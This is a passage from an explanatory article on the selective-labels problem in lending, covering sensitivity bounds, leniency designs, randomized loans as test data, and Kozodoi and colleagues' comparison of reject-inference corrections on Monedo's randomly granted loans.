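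Here the bank could detect the error, because the lenient officer's borrowers alone repaid 690 loans per 1,000 applicants, so the overall repayment rate can't be as low as 67.5%. Usually the data contain no such contradiction. Chen and colleagues call the assumptions needed for an exact answer overly strong. They also give bounds on the answer and a way to train a classifier from those bounds.

Estimation is harder when a bank has many officers who each handle few applications. *Leniency Designs* (2025), a guide for economists, warns that the usual instrumental-variables estimator, two-stage least squares, can then be biased, because an officer's measured leniency partly reflects the decision it is supposed to predict. The guide recommends a method that leaves each case out when measuring the leniency of the officer who handled it.

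De-Arteaga and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, point out that applicants whom every loan officer would refuse never appear in the labelled data. They propose assuming a bad outcome for cases that experts consistently reject. In the loan example, that would count as defaulters the 10% of applicants whom both officers would refuse, though 60% of them would repay. The estimated repayment rate would be 69%.

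### Stating how different the hidden cases could be

A bank with only one officer can still report how its conclusions depend on an assumption about the refused applicants. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) assumes that the odds of the outcome differ by at most a factor of Γ between observed and hidden cases with the same features. If Γ is 2, the odds among hidden cases are between half and twice the observed odds.

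In the lower income band, the odds of repayment among borrowers are 84 to 16, or 5.25. If the odds among refused applicants differ from this by at most a factor of 2, their repayment rate is between 72% and 91%, and the overall rate is between 78% and 88%. The true overall rate is 75%, which falls outside this range because the odds actually differ by a factor of 2.7. A limit of 3 gives an overall range of 74% to 89%, which includes the true rate. The bank can't determine from its loan book which limit to use.

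Mansouri also shows that unlimited data from the same selection process may not be enough to tell which of two models is better. Suppose every case has the same features and only a quarter of cases have labels, half of them 0 and half 1. One model always predicts 0 and the other always predicts 1. Both are wrong on half the labelled cases, but the first is far better overall if every hidden label is 0, and the second is far better if every hidden label is 1.

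Mansouri proposes recovering some of the hidden outcomes, starting with those that would most reduce the uncertainty about a model's largest errors relative to their cost. In experiments that hid known loan repayments, recovering about 16% of the hidden outcomes this way removed a median of 61% of the uncertainty, compared with 16% when the outcomes were chosen at random. These figures apply to one model and one threshold for a large error, and the calculation still assumes that the chosen Γ is right for the outcomes that stay hidden. A lender would also have to grant some loans it would otherwise refuse, because it can't look up how they would have turned out.

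### What random loans provide

If the bank lends to a random sample of applicants regardless of the officer's opinion, it gets a test set that represents all applicants. With 200 such loans in the lower band, the estimated repayment rate would be about 75% with a standard error of 3 points, which is precise enough to reject a rate of 84%. The bank should check the predictions as well as their uncertainty intervals, because Howe's networks without an instrument had nearly the right coverage despite a large bias.

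Loans made to randomly chosen applicants are also the most useful kind of external data, because they include the outcome, repayment, for every type of applicant, even those below the lender's usual minimum credit score. The random decision to lend is a valid instrument by design, and it raises the chosen applicants' chance of approval to 100%.

The bank can use that instrument to test the independence that ordinary loans leave untestable. Half of the band would have got loans anyway and 84% of them would repay, so the rate among the other half must be

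(0.75 − 0.5 × 0.84) / 0.5 = 66%.

A difference between 84% and 66% at the same income shows that recorded income doesn't explain selection. The bank can also compare the 66% with the rate implied by Heckman's model or a graph-based formula for refused applicants.

The bank could save money by drawing the sample only from applicants the officer has refused, since it already has outcomes for the others. With 100 of these loans and the 500 ordinary ones, the standard error of the overall rate would be 2.5 points. That is smaller than it would be with 200 loans to applicants in general, about 100 of whom the officer would refuse. At a break-even rate of 80%, the expected loss on the 100 loans equals the profit on about 70 good ones.

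The sample doesn't have to be uniform either. If the bank sets each applicant's chance of a random loan using recorded features alone, it knows the exact importance weights. *Learning from Uncertainty-Dependent Missing Labels for Semi-Supervised Classification* (Wang, Wu and McLachlan, 2026) shows that choosing which cases to label based on a classifier's uncertainty can be more informative than choosing the same number at random, provided the choice depends only on the features.

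### Results from a lender that tried it

Kozodoi and colleagues tested corrections on 1,967 loans that Monedo had granted at random, including to applicants it would normally have refused. They trained each model on ordinary loans and scored it on the random ones. The table shows two measures. The first is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen bad borrower as riskier than a randomly chosen good one. The second is the share of bad loans if the lender approved only the safest-looking applicants, averaged over approval rates from 20% to 40%.

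| Correction | Correct ranking | Bad loans among those approved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.8% | 23.9% |
| Heckman-type model for two-valued outcomes | 74.4% | 30.2% |
| Two-step Heckman model with decision trees | 80.3% | 23.8% |
| Importance weighting | 80.4% | 23.5% |
| Inferred labels for some refused applicants | 81.7% | 22.1% |

The last method, Kozodoi and colleagues' own, repeatedly labels refused applicants for whom a simple model makes confident predictions, leaving out those very unlike any borrower. It then trains a more flexible model on the enlarged data.

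The better of the two versions of Heckman's correction made almost no difference, and the other did considerable harm. Kozodoi and colleagues suggest that the data's 2,409 features were too many for the probit model, and that Monedo's automated approvals left little selection on unobservables to correct. In their simulations, the Heckman model did very badly when the recorded features explained approval, but it beat their method once staff overruled more than a fifth of decisions for a reason missing from the data. The Monedo results are therefore weak evidence about lenders whose staff use their own judgement.

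Selection harmed evaluation more than training. In one simulation, a test on accepted applicants predicted that 1.4% of approved loans would go bad, when the true figure was 21%. To reduce such errors, Kozodoi and colleagues assign each refused applicant a random outcome using the default probability from an existing scorecard, calculate the model's performance, and average over many repetitions. At Monedo, this cut the typical error in predicting the share of bad loans from 3.6 percentage points to 1.3. Importance weighting reduced it only to 3.2.

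This method is only as good as the existing scorecard's predictions for refused applicants. In the lower income band, a scorecard trained on the loan book would give refused applicants an 84% chance of repaying, and the evaluation would wrongly confirm that rate. The evidence that the method worked at Monedo came from the random loans.

Kozodoi and colleagues estimate that better training would add $2.97 of profit to an average loan of $375, and that better evaluation would add $29.27. The second figure is inconsistent with their statement that better evaluation raises the return by at most 5.67 cents per dollar lent, which would be about $21 on that loan. By either figure, the gain from better evaluation is several times the gain from better training.

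They don't report what the random loans cost. About 530 more of them defaulted than would have among the same number of Monedo's ordinary loans. Under the study's assumptions about interest and losses, the extra defaults would have cost roughly $117,000.

### Cheaper experiments and substitutes

*Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025) proposes limiting both how often a bank lends to applicants below its usual threshold and how far below it goes. This caps the cost, but the bank still learns nothing about applicants below the lower limit. The paper also considers very small loans as a first test. They put less money at risk, but someone who repays a small loan on time may still default on a large one.

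Other lenders' records can sometimes replace an experiment. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021), a study of American mortgages, uses rejected applicants' repayment records on credit cards, car loans and other debts. More than 90% of the applicants had at least one other loan product. The study checks how well defaults on other debts predict mortgage defaults, but only among people who got mortgages, so the check has the same selection problem.

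Randomizing decisions may cost much less in fields other than lending. In *JUBILEE* (2026), a simulation of debt collection, making 8% of decisions at random lowered the performance score by about 0.5%, or around $1.50 per decision. A collector who tries the wrong approach puts no new money at risk, but a bank can lose most of a loan.
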